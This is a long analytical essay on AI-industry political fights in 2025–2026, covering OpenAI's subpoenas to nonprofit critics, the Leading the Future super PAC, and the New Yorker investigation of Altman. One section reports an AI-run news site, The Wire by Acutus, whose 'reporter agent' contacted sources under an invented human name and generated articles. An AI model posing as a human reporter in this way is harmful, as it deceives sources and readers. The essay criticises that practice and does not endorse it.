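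In July, after trying to subpoena CANI, OpenAI complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission that the group had broken lobbying rules and was hiding ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The complaint was a better way to settle that question than a subpoena in a lawsuit CANI wasn't a party to, because the regulator could examine the funding without giving OpenAI the group's private correspondence.

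The public evidence about all seven is as follows.

| Group | Role in Musk's lawsuit | Connection with Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief supporting some of his arguments | None shown. Calvin says Musk never funded the group or spoke to it. |
| The Midas Project | None | None shown. Johnston says he never took Musk's money and has criticized xAI harshly. |
| Ekō, a consumer campaign group | None | None shown. It campaigned for his removal from a government post. |
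| LASST | None | None shown. It has criticized him publicly. |
| San Francisco Foundation | None reported | None shown. It had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with him. |
| CANI | None reported | None shown. It denies that he funded it. |
| Future of Life Institute | None reported | He gave it $10 million for AI safety research in 2015. |

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is the only one of these nonprofits with a known financial tie to Musk. He donated to it for research in 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI. OpenAI was entitled to ask whether he still supported it. The requests to Encode also named the institute alongside Musk and Meta, perhaps because OpenAI thought Musk could be working through it. That was reasonable to check, but a ten-year-old research donation is hardly evidence of a campaign in 2025.

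Ekō is the least likely of the suspected groups to have been funded by Musk. Earlier that year it had put up a billboard in Times Square that showed Musk wearing a crown and asked passers-by to contact Congress. According to Belanger (2025), in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, executive director Emma Ruby-Sachs said Ekō had told OpenAI before the subpoena arrived that it campaigned against Musk and got more than 70 percent of its money from small donors.

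O'Leary's explanation of the search went beyond the lawsuit. She said OpenAI wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its competitors. According to Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, the suspected backers included Dustin Moskovitz and Pierre Omidyar, both investors in Anthropic. A donation from either man could not help prove that Musk had harassed OpenAI.

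OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk paid for or directed any of the seven groups' criticism. Its web page about the dispute still alleges a "smear campaign headed by Elon and his intermediaries", but names no intermediaries. In April 2026 the company asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). The trial did not settle the matter, since the jury found in May 2026 only that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

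### What the court ruled

Critics of the subpoenas often cite a court's August 2025 rebuke of OpenAI. The judge had allowed the company to investigate Musk's takeover bid, but was reconsidering after "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was trying to "drive through this opening". *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge blocked further discovery about the bid and any part Meta had played in it, and said that discovery would have to wait.

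The reported ruling was about the bid and Meta, though Mowshowitz treated it as a judgment on the demands to Encode. Only one of the nine requests to Encode was mainly about a bid. The ruling still shows that a judge who knew the case thought OpenAI was asking for too much. No reported decision addresses the requests about funders, governance documents or SB 53. Encode objected in writing and, by Calvin's account, heard nothing more, so no judge had to decide whether the requests were proper.

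### Jason Kwon's defense

Calvin made the SB 53 request public on 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. He wrote that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a "pretext" to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, the OpenAI executive who had apologized for the exit contracts, answered him on X the same day.

Kwon wrote that OpenAI was defending itself against Musk, who he said wanted to damage the company for his own financial benefit. He said Encode was one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support and had not fully disclosed its funding, and he found it odd that a safety organization would take Musk's side. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He argued that subpoenas were a routine way to find out, that they implied no fault, and that a group with no relevant documents could just say so.

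Kwon also denied that the demand was about SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI had not opposed the bill but had offered comments on "harmonization with other standards". It had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, let government institutes in the US and Britain test its models, and told its staff that they were free to disagree with it about regulation. He said that sheriff's deputies often deliver legal papers as a second job, and that the one who came to Calvin's door at dinnertime had phoned first. He also said that the lawyers on both sides had been civil. He published the requests so that people could judge them.

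When others objected, he posted again. He wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that some of them, "like the Midas Project", were suddenly formed. He said that asking for "all" documents was standard language, which lawyers expect to narrow in negotiation. The subpoena to Johnston did not mention SB 53.

OpenAI's explanation is partly sound. Encode had chosen to file in the case, and OpenAI could fairly ask whether Musk had encouraged it to. The deputy's visit was probably less sinister than it sounded. Calvin had told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he received strange calls for several days beforehand, which fits Kwon's account. Ray Seilie, a litigator whom NBC News interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a full day. He thought asking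 only for documents suggested that OpenAI was sincerely looking for a connection with Musk.

Kwon was also closer to the truth about The Midas Project's age than Johnston's reply implied. Johnston said the group was 19 months old, which puts its founding around March 2024, and Musk first sued at the end of that February. But many people started organizations to monitor AI companies in those years, so the timing is a coincidence. Kwon offered no other evidence against the group.

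He was least convincing about SB 53. In a letter to Newsom's office, OpenAI had urged California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European code. Calvin told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that this might have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the bill's main requirements. A company can sincerely prefer one set of rules to several, but "did not oppose" is a generous description of a request that could have had that effect.

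### Breadth and timing

The wording of the nine requests is better evidence about OpenAI's purpose than anything either side wrote on X. One request concerned an open letter about the restructuring and asked only for documents about Musk's involvement in it, so OpenAI's lawyers knew how to limit a request to him. The SB 53 request covered everything about the bill and mentioned Musk only as an example. Kwon's point about the word "all" does not explain this difference, because both requests begin with that word.

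Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, made the strongest legal criticism. He accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to relevant information from outsiders if its requests were well founded and narrow. But he argued that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to the case, that nonprofits file such briefs all the time, and that Encode's brief already included information about its funding. He also pointed out that Delaware's attorney general had filed one. LASST, Ekō and The Midas Project had filed nothing, and Page observed that their link to Encode was that they had all campaigned against the restructuring. He acknowledged that he was not neutral, since he had worked with several of the groups on the *Not For Private Gain* letter, but his description of the requests can be checked against their text.

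The timing of the subpoenas looks bad for OpenAI, but the lawsuit's schedule probably explains it. Calvin received his in August, while legislators were debating SB 53, and Johnston received his the same month, while the attorneys general were considering the restructuring. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury his group in paperwork. But the court had just allowed the counterclaims to proceed, and Kwon said discovery had closed by 10 October. Lawyers working to that deadline would have sent their subpoenas at about the same time whatever was happening in Sacramento.

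Nobody outside OpenAI knows who decided what to ask for. Robert Weissman, the co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the subpoenas "100 percent intended to intimidate", but the evidence can't prove that. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he was not sure that this was any better. His explanation fits the careless breadth of the requests, but an oversight became harder to believe once Kwon had read and defended them.

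To find out whether Musk was funding the groups, OpenAI needed only the requests that named him. It could have sent those to all seven with little burden on anyone, and two had already answered. Its demands for the name of every funder, every document about OpenAI's governance and every message about a bill went well beyond that question, and they put pressure on political speech whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it.

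Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said something similar in public. He had defended Altman after the board crisis and called the "Right to Warn" letter a serious mistake, so he was not a habitual critic of the company. "This doesn't seem great," he wrote, adding that saying so might put his whole career at risk. He agreed that Musk was "out to get us", but thought there was plenty of public material to fight him with. Kwon's posts admitted no mistake, but Achiam recalled that OpenAI had admitted and corrected one in its exit contracts. He drew the lesson that the company could lose the public's trust if it ever seemed "to put the little guy in our crosshairs".

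### What the subpoenas cost the groups

Johnston learned from lawyers that he did not have to produce everything OpenAI had asked for. He then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Insurers dislike covering customers already involved in a legal fight, so they had reason to refuse without any encouragement from OpenAI. The refusals were still serious for a group with one employee, which would have to pay for its next legal dispute itself. "It kind of made us uninsurable," Johnston told Field, "and that's another way of constraining speech."

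Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He had kept quiet about the SB 53 request for weeks to keep attention on the bill's merits rather than on a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI. He told the San Francisco Standard that if OpenAI's aim was to make Encode's work harder, it had partly succeeded.

Neither man stopped criticizing OpenAI, and the subpoenas brought them a much larger audience. The subpoenas also helped Musk. After Helen Toner wrote that OpenAI did some things well but criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work", Musk shared her post and added that OpenAI "was built on a lie". His post received almost 30 million views, according to X.

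Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation regretted that attention had gone to the subpoenas. She wanted people to ask who would control the charity's assets and how large a share of the new company it would get. The attorneys general approved the restructuring that October, with conditions on oversight, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

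## October 2025 to August 2026: labels, election spending and an AI-written news site

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's lawyers looked for evidence that Elon Musk was funding the company's critics. That autumn David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people for commercial gain, and then accused a few billionaires of manufacturing the public's distrust of AI. By the following spring, similar accusations were circulating in an election campaign, on anonymous social media accounts and on a news website with almost no human writers.

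### Anthropic and regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay expressing both hope and fear about AI's progress. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture happens when a company gets rules written to suit itself, for instance by backing requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

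Sacks was right that Anthropic wanted regulation and worked for it. The company had endorsed SB 53, the California bill that OpenAI asked Encode about in its subpoena. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that Anthropic later gave $20 million to Public First, a political group formed to counter the industry's main election fund. But as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in his answer to Sacks, the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties fall on Anthropic and spare nearly every start-up. Sacks could reasonably have argued, without calling Anthropic's fear insincere, that one state law invites stricter ones or that safety rules suit a company that advertises itself as the safe choice.

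There is little evidence that Amodei's concern about AI safety is a pose. He co-wrote a well-known paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. People can sincerely hold a belief and also profit from it, and Sacks offered evidence only about the profit. Sacks had interests of his own, as a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies.

### Who pays for warnings about AI

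A month later, Sacks widened the accusation, blaming Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. "Doomer" is a disparaging term for people who warn that AI could cause catastrophe. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of organizations that favor strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud. By her count, they had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy, was "by far" the largest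 donor.

The funding claims are broadly right, and the foundation did not dispute them in its statement to Fortune. It said that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, and that the foundation supported nonpartisan work on both.

Sacks's description of the funding as "propaganda money" is much less accurate, because Weiss-Blatt's total includes research as well as advocacy. As Roytburg noted, Open Philanthropy has funded technical work at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

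A later, larger figure has the same weakness of including causes other than AI. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, reported that a network of donors around Moskovitz's foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post presented those numbers as spending by "doomers" in an article that Bubbles reposted. But the foundation also pays for malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, and the article didn't give the share for AI. The report's count of $611 million in donations to candidates and political groups is more relevant, but it too covers every cause the donors care about.

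Sacks also needed to show that the money had changed public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap may have other causes, because the two countries differ in many ways besides the presence of effective altruists, including who controls the news. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people's worries about AI aren't the ones the billionaires talk about, and that people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs more than extinction. If he is right, the public mostly hasn't adopted the message the donors have been funding.

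Weiss-Blatt's map is still useful because a legislator who hears the same warning from twenty organizations may take it for twenty independent judgments, when one foundation supports most of those groups. Funders also influence which researchers have jobs, so research on AI risk probably leans toward its funders' concerns. Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group The Midas Project was among those OpenAI subpoenaed, accepts part of this. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) wrote that many well-funded groups are trying to publicize AI risk and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

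That skepticism is most useful for claims that rest heavily on the forecaster's judgment, such as a forecast that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending civilization. But beliefs can also attract funding, because donors look for people who already agree with them. Weiss-Blatt called the movement "top down", which may describe how it grew, but the number of donations Moskovitz has made cannot show whether advanced AI is dangerous.

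### The suggestion of foreign influence

In 2026 some officials began to point to foreign governments as well. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on 10 June, provided the best evidence. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI had banned and thought were probably run from China. One group had produced comments and images claiming that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and was connected to a network of probably fake accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

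OpenAI wrote that the operators had seized on existing concerns, and that it had found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". A month later Alethea, a firm that sells advice on digital risks, counted around 700 mentions of data centers by Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June. That is about four a day across all three countries, and only some were aimed at Americans.

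Some politicians went further. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, told Fox Business that "some of this propaganda is being effective" in turning people against data centers, according to Roth's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*. Senator Tom Cotton warned the acting attorney general about foreign adversaries exploiting the public's fears. Yet a Gallup poll in March had found that 71 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, would oppose a data center where they live. Only 53 percent would oppose a nuclear power plant. Four state media items a day are a poor explanation for a majority that large, and neither OpenAI nor Alethea claimed they explained it. Jessica Brandt, a former intelligence official, told The New York Times that foreign actors were exploiting the American debate rather than manufacturing it.

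Roth feared that critics would censor themselves to avoid being called foreign agents or dupes. He gave no example of anyone who had, but the worry is reasonable because a resident who complains about an electricity bill cannot prove that she didn't get the idea from a Chinese account.

### Leading the Future and the campaign against Alex Bores

Technology investors and executives founded Leading the Future in 2025 as a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It promised to support politicians of both parties who wanted a "national framework" for AI rules, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Its first big advertising campaign, worth $10 million, called for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

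Lorenz (2026) found in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* that the super PAC had reported $140 million in contributions and commitments by April 2026, with $51 million available to spend. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $25 million. The super PAC is run by two political operatives, Zac Moffatt, who heads the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer.

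In November 2025 the super PAC announced its first target, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running in a crowded Democratic primary for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which set safety standards for developers of advanced AI. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Vlasto called Bores a tool of the effective altruism movement. Bores replied, "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman."

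Weigel reported no evidence for Vlasto's charge. Even if effective altruists had written the RAISE Act, voters would still have needed to know whether its requirements were sensible. Weigel thought the attack had backfired, because Bores was not close to being the front-runner and the opposition of a $100 million fund brought him attention he could not have bought.

The early boost did not last, or was not enough. Leading the Future spent millions against Bores, and he lost the primary in June 2026. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, counts the race as a success for the group. The spending may have helped defeat him, but one loss in a crowded field can't show its effect, since Bores had started behind. Other politicians might reasonably take the result as a warning whether or not the money decided the race. The crypto super PAC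 that the organizers used as a model had relied on that effect.

Shortly before the primary, the super PAC endorsed the RAISE Act but continued to oppose Bores. New York's governor had negotiated changes to the bill before signing it, so the group could say it was endorsing a milder law than the one Bores first proposed.

Leading the Future has a sister organization, Build American AI, a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, revealed that marketing agencies acting for Build American AI were offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. The agencies had approached Lorenz herself. Leading the Future's representative defended the effort by saying that "dark money doomer groups" had spent millions on misinformation. Build American AI also fits the definition of dark money, which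 is political spending whose source the public cannot see.

Build American AI also claimed nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, whom it had recruited largely through paid advertising. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* compares this with Stand With Crypto, an industry-backed campaign that graded politicians and sent its members to lobby Congress. Political groups commonly recruit supporters through advertising, and some of these people surely agree with the group. But calling supporters "grassroots" without mentioning the advertisements comes close to astroturfing, which means presenting a paid campaign as spontaneous public opinion.

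### How close the super PAC is to OpenAI

Neither the critics' description of Leading the Future nor OpenAI's fits all the evidence. Critics often call it "OpenAI's super PAC", while OpenAI says that the two are separate and that Brockman donated in a personal capacity.

In February 2026 Brockman told WIRED that his political donations served OpenAI's mission, according to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, took part in early conversations about the super PAC with Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs. He told WIRED that he was "not involved" any longer. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that people who work on AI policy believe Lehane picked Vlasto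 to help run the super PAC, and that neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked.

On 1 June OpenAI said in a post that it "does not direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations". It added, in bold type, that no outside political group spoke for it. Transformer then published text messages that Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, had sent to one of its reporters on 3 May. "I'm funded by four separate entities," he wrote, and "OpenAI is just one of them". In a later message he said that the corporate funders "all have a say" through Moffatt and Vlasto.

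Leading the Future answered that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer was probably using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. The denials were unequivocal, and OpenAI would have taken a large risk by lying about something it had just assured its own staff of. But outsiders cannot check, because Build American AI, unlike a super PAC, does not have to name its donors. Even if Leamer meant Brockman, he ran the nonprofit, thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's and believed that it bought influence. He also wrote that Leading the Future funded his group, so Brockman's money may have reached it even if Brockman never donated to it directly.

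Congressional staff seem to have drawn the same conclusion as Leamer. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that their offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon objected that the super PAC and OpenAI's policy team held opposite views on some issues, which was true for a while. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315, which a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed. Then Build American AI endorsed SB 315 too. Transformer noted that this change closely followed OpenAI's. It could be a sign of OpenAI's influence, although the bill had already passed and Build American AI gave up nothing by endorsing it.

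OpenAI's employees tested the relationship more than anyone outside the company did. In May some of them confronted Lehane at a tense meeting and pressed him to explain the company's position, one employee told Transformer. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the strategy chief who had defended the subpoenas, showed staff the 1 June post before it was published. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the post and added that he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC. In July WIRED reported that employees had given more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC.

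In a June Slack message that Yildirim quotes, Brockman told colleagues he felt "terrible" that the group kept reflecting on OpenAI. "I've been thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it," he wrote. He had no plans to donate more. At the end of September, The New York Times reported that he would not pay the second half of the $50 million he and his wife had promised. He faced pressure from outside the company as well as from employees, since about a hundred Democratic campaign workers had just asked their party's leaders to refuse the super PAC's money.

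His message suggests that he did more than give money, since he at least thought he might be able to change the group's course. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the critics' slogan. OpenAI's president was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, and the company's head of public affairs helped at the start, but nobody has shown that OpenAI paid for the group or gave it orders.

### How The Wire by Acutus worked

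In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had received one of OpenAI's subpoenas the year before, got an email under the name Michael Chen. It asked for comments for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee, to run on a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The email gave the article's full title before anyone had been interviewed, framed the subject in loaded terms and offered only written questions and answers. Calvin sent it to Johnston, who could find no reporter by that name. Johnston ran the email through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified it as entirely AI-generated.

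Johnston then examined the whole site in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. The site had gone online on 29 December 2025 and had published 94 articles in under four months, on subjects including AI policy, pharmacy reform and Senate races. It advertised "independent reporting" but named no editors or writers. Pangram flagged 69 percent of the articles as fully AI-written and 28 percent as partly AI-written, and classified three articles as human-written.

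Detectors make mistakes, but Johnston had better evidence. Every website sends code to its visitors' browsers, and Acutus's code included the private screens on which its operators made the articles. From these he reconstructed the procedure:

1. The operator created a topic and typed in background for the AI to use, with suggested questions for an "AI interviewer".
2. The interviewing software, which the code also called a "reporter agent", submitted the interviews it had gathered. Michael Chen appears to have been this software.
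3. The operator pressed a button labeled "Generate Story Draft", and could press "Regenerate" for another version.
4. An AI reviewer checked the draft for style, accurate quotations, sources and facts. It proposed corrections, which somebody then accepted or dismissed.
5. The operator published the article, and a feed offered it free to other news outlets.

The site also left its database, which included the time of each editing step, open to anyone who knew the address. In the median article, the first and last problems raised by the AI reviewer were resolved 44 seconds apart. The operator typically published the article 10 seconds later. An editor could have read the article beforehand, so the 44 seconds may not be all the human attention it received. But the AI reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was still "needs_revision" when Acutus published them.

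Some of the quotations came from other websites, and others came from unnamed Republican strategists whose remarks suited the article's argument. At least one came from a real person, Harvard Business School professor Joseph Fuller, who seems to have been deceived. He wrote that he was pleased to have shared his thoughts with a production of "independent journalists".

### The article about John Sherman's clients

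Acutus used the same methods on critics of AI. John Sherman, a longtime broadcast journalist who now campaigns on AI safety, had suggested on his podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the danger. It was fair to report this remark, which came close to excusing arson and could reasonably affect how far a reader trusts Sherman.

But the article also covered Sherman's source of income, a video production and consulting firm unrelated to the podcast. Acutus named the firm's clients and said it had asked each of them whether they knew what he had said and "whether they intended to continue working with his firm". None would comment, though the article added that one had "privately indicated" that it no longer worked with him. Acutus also named a former lieutenant governor who advised his nonprofit, and complained that she "did not denounce the calls for violence".

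The questions put Sherman's livelihood at risk, though the clients' answers could not have told readers anything about AI or what he meant. The questions apparently came from software, on behalf of people who did not give their names, and reached clients who had every reason to think a reporter was about to write about them. If a company had dismissed him over the podcast, he would at least have known who had done it and could have argued with them.

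### Who was behind the site

Johnston argued that the evidence pointed to Leading the Future. The first connection was Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Only four posts on X had ever linked to Acutus, and Hynes had written or shared two of them. Many of the site's articles were about New Hampshire, where Hynes is based, or suited the interests of his firm's listed clients, including the drug manufacturers' trade association. One article quoted Hynes as an independent voice. Novus's listed clients also included Targeted Victory, whose chief executive is Moffatt.

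| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrote most of the articles | The site's code and its open database | Documented |
| Novus ran Acutus | Hynes's posts, his appearance as a source, and articles that suited his clients | Circumstantial |
| Novus worked for Targeted Victory | Novus's own client list | Documented, but not what the work was |
| Targeted Victory is tied to Leading the Future | Moffatt runs the firm and co-founded the super PAC | Documented |
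| A contractor for Leading the Future used Acutus | The super PAC's statement after the exposure | Documented, by its own account |
| Leading the Future knew about or ordered the articles | The links above, and articles that matched its arguments | Circumstantial, and denied |
| OpenAI paid for Acutus | Brockman's gifts to the super PAC | Not shown |

Futurism judged the original evidence "not a smoking gun", which was right at the time. Leading the Future then disclosed a stronger link than any Johnston had found. In a statement that Obsolete reproduces, it said it had not known of the platform and did not use it, but that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". It said it had ended its dealings with the vendor, which it did not name.

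The statement may be true. Political groups hire firms that hire other firms, and the people at the top often don't know what the people at the bottom are doing. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* adds that this arrangement is useful because it lets those at the top avoid knowing. An invoice or contract would show what the vendor had been asked to deliver, but the super PAC has published neither.

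Johnston went beyond his evidence when he wrote that OpenAI "now appears to be funding" Acutus, an AI-powered news organization. He had linked the site only indirectly, through several steps, to a group that had taken money from OpenAI's president. He also wondered whether Acutus had run on OpenAI's models, but gave no evidence that it had.

He was not a neutral investigator. He had his own dispute with OpenAI over its subpoenas, and he wrote that the same political operation was attacking him personally through an anonymous account that posted AI-generated messages. A reader of his article asked that the publication, which The Midas Project runs, say more about who writes for it and who funds it. That was a fair request, given that the article was an exposé of an anonymous news site. His motives matter most in judging the links he inferred, and very little in judging the code and the database,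 which any visitor could open.

By August the site was still online but had published nothing since the exposure. Plagiarism Today called it a "dismal failure", with almost no traffic. Few people can have changed their minds about AI because of Acutus. The harm fell mainly on the people it contacted and wrote about, since even an article with very few readers can damage someone if those readers are the person's clients.

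### "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer"

In June 2026 Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who warn about AI, and the other, "John Doomer", pretended to be such a person. "John Doomer" claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away, called supporters of AI "organic drone[s]" and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' cooling systems. One of its posts showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911".

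It published that post two weeks before the first of the attacks on Sam Altman's home. Several people linked to the super PAC afterwards blamed the violence on inflammatory talk by AI's critics, though a contractor on their own side had been producing some of the talk they condemned. Acutus also ran articles arguing that the critics' talk was to blame.

Days later Build American AI admitted that an "outside vendor" was behind several of the anonymous accounts that Lorenz and Johnston had exposed, Transformer reported. The admission established that Build American AI had, at least indirectly, employed whoever ran those accounts. The evidence on Acutus never quite established who employed the people behind it. The admission does not show whether anyone at Build American AI approved the posts, read them or knew that "John Doomer" existed. It came within about a week of OpenAI's 1 June post,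 which had asked advocacy groups not to use "tactics like astroturfing".

Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states as fact that the super PAC paid for false calls to violence. The group had worked with Johnston on The OpenAI Files, so it is not an independent check on him. Its headline goes beyond the evidence, because the admission came from Build American AI and concerned a vendor, and because the rifle post, though menacing, did not call for an attack. Some readers may have taken the account for a parody, given its name. "False flag" is fair in one respect, because the account pretended to belong to the people it was meant to embarrass.

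The newsletter also reported that the material included jokes using pictures of people with Down syndrome, and that almost the only people who shared it were Kwon and people affiliated with the super PAC, including Vlasto. Sharing a post doesn't prove that either man knew who had written it. It was still strange for Kwon to share it, since his company was telling its employees that month that it disliked the super PAC's tactics.

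## April to May 2026: The New Yorker investigation and the former directors' testimony in Musk v. Altman

In early April 2026 The New Yorker published a long investigation of Sam Altman. Its reporters used their own names, unlike the people behind Acutus and the "John Doomer" account, though many of their sources were anonymous. A few weeks later, some of the people in the article testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI in federal court in Oakland. Between the article and the testimony, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home, and several people blamed critics of Altman or of AI.

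### What the investigation found

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz worked on the article for more than a year and spoke to over a hundred people connected with Altman. They spoke to Altman more than a dozen times, including the final fact-checking, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a transcript of a radio interview with them. The interviewer, New Yorker editor David Remnick, mentioned that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a business deal with OpenAI. If the deal had any influence, it would probably have made the article gentler.

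Marantz said the memos behind Altman's dismissal in 2023 "don't contain a single smoking gun", though people in Silicon Valley had wondered for years whether they revealed one terrible secret. The article's central claim was that Altman had misled colleagues so often, about small and large things, that many of them no longer trusted him with a dangerous technology. In a review, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted some of its examples, among them allegations that Altman had offered the same job to two people and told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream. Farrow added that Altman had apparently once claimed to be a table tennis champion and proved to be one of the worst players in the office. Altman said he had probably been joking.

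Readers see only the incidents that the reporters chose, so the better-documented ones deserve the most weight. In one, Altman privately agreed with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if they both asked him to. All three confirmed the agreement, although Brockman called it informal and "purely altruistic". The directors were alarmed when they later learned of it, which was reasonable because deciding when the chief executive should leave was their job.

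The insults deserve much less weight. More than one source, including an unnamed board member, called Altman "sociopathic", but reporters can't check an insult against notes or other witnesses as they can an anonymous account of a meeting. Farrow did not adopt the word. He said he had finished the work "not thinking of Sam Altman as a villain", and he thought Altman's own explanation, that he avoids conflict and tries to please people, was very likely true.

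### Earlier critics inside OpenAI

The article also described how OpenAI's leaders and their allies had treated critics other than the 2023 directors. When OpenAI negotiated its first deal with Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI, mainly demanded that the company keep its charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and help it instead. Altman agreed. Amodei then found a new clause that let Microsoft block any merger, which would have made the promise hard to keep. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the clause existed, even though Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this.

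Months later, according to Amodei's notes, Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied having said anything. A person briefed on the exchange recalled that Altman then denied making the accusation and that Daniela answered, "You just said that." Altman told the magazine that he did not remember it quite this way, and that he had accused the Amodeis only of "political behavior".

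Altman accepts that he challenged the Amodeis about their conduct. The two versions differ over the word "coup" and whether he took it back. He may have had reason to suspect organized opposition, because the Amodeis left with several colleagues in 2020 to found Anthropic. But leaving a company is not a coup, and the article reports no evidence of a plot. The exact words remain uncertain because Amodei is now a competitor and the person who described Altman's denial had only been briefed on it.

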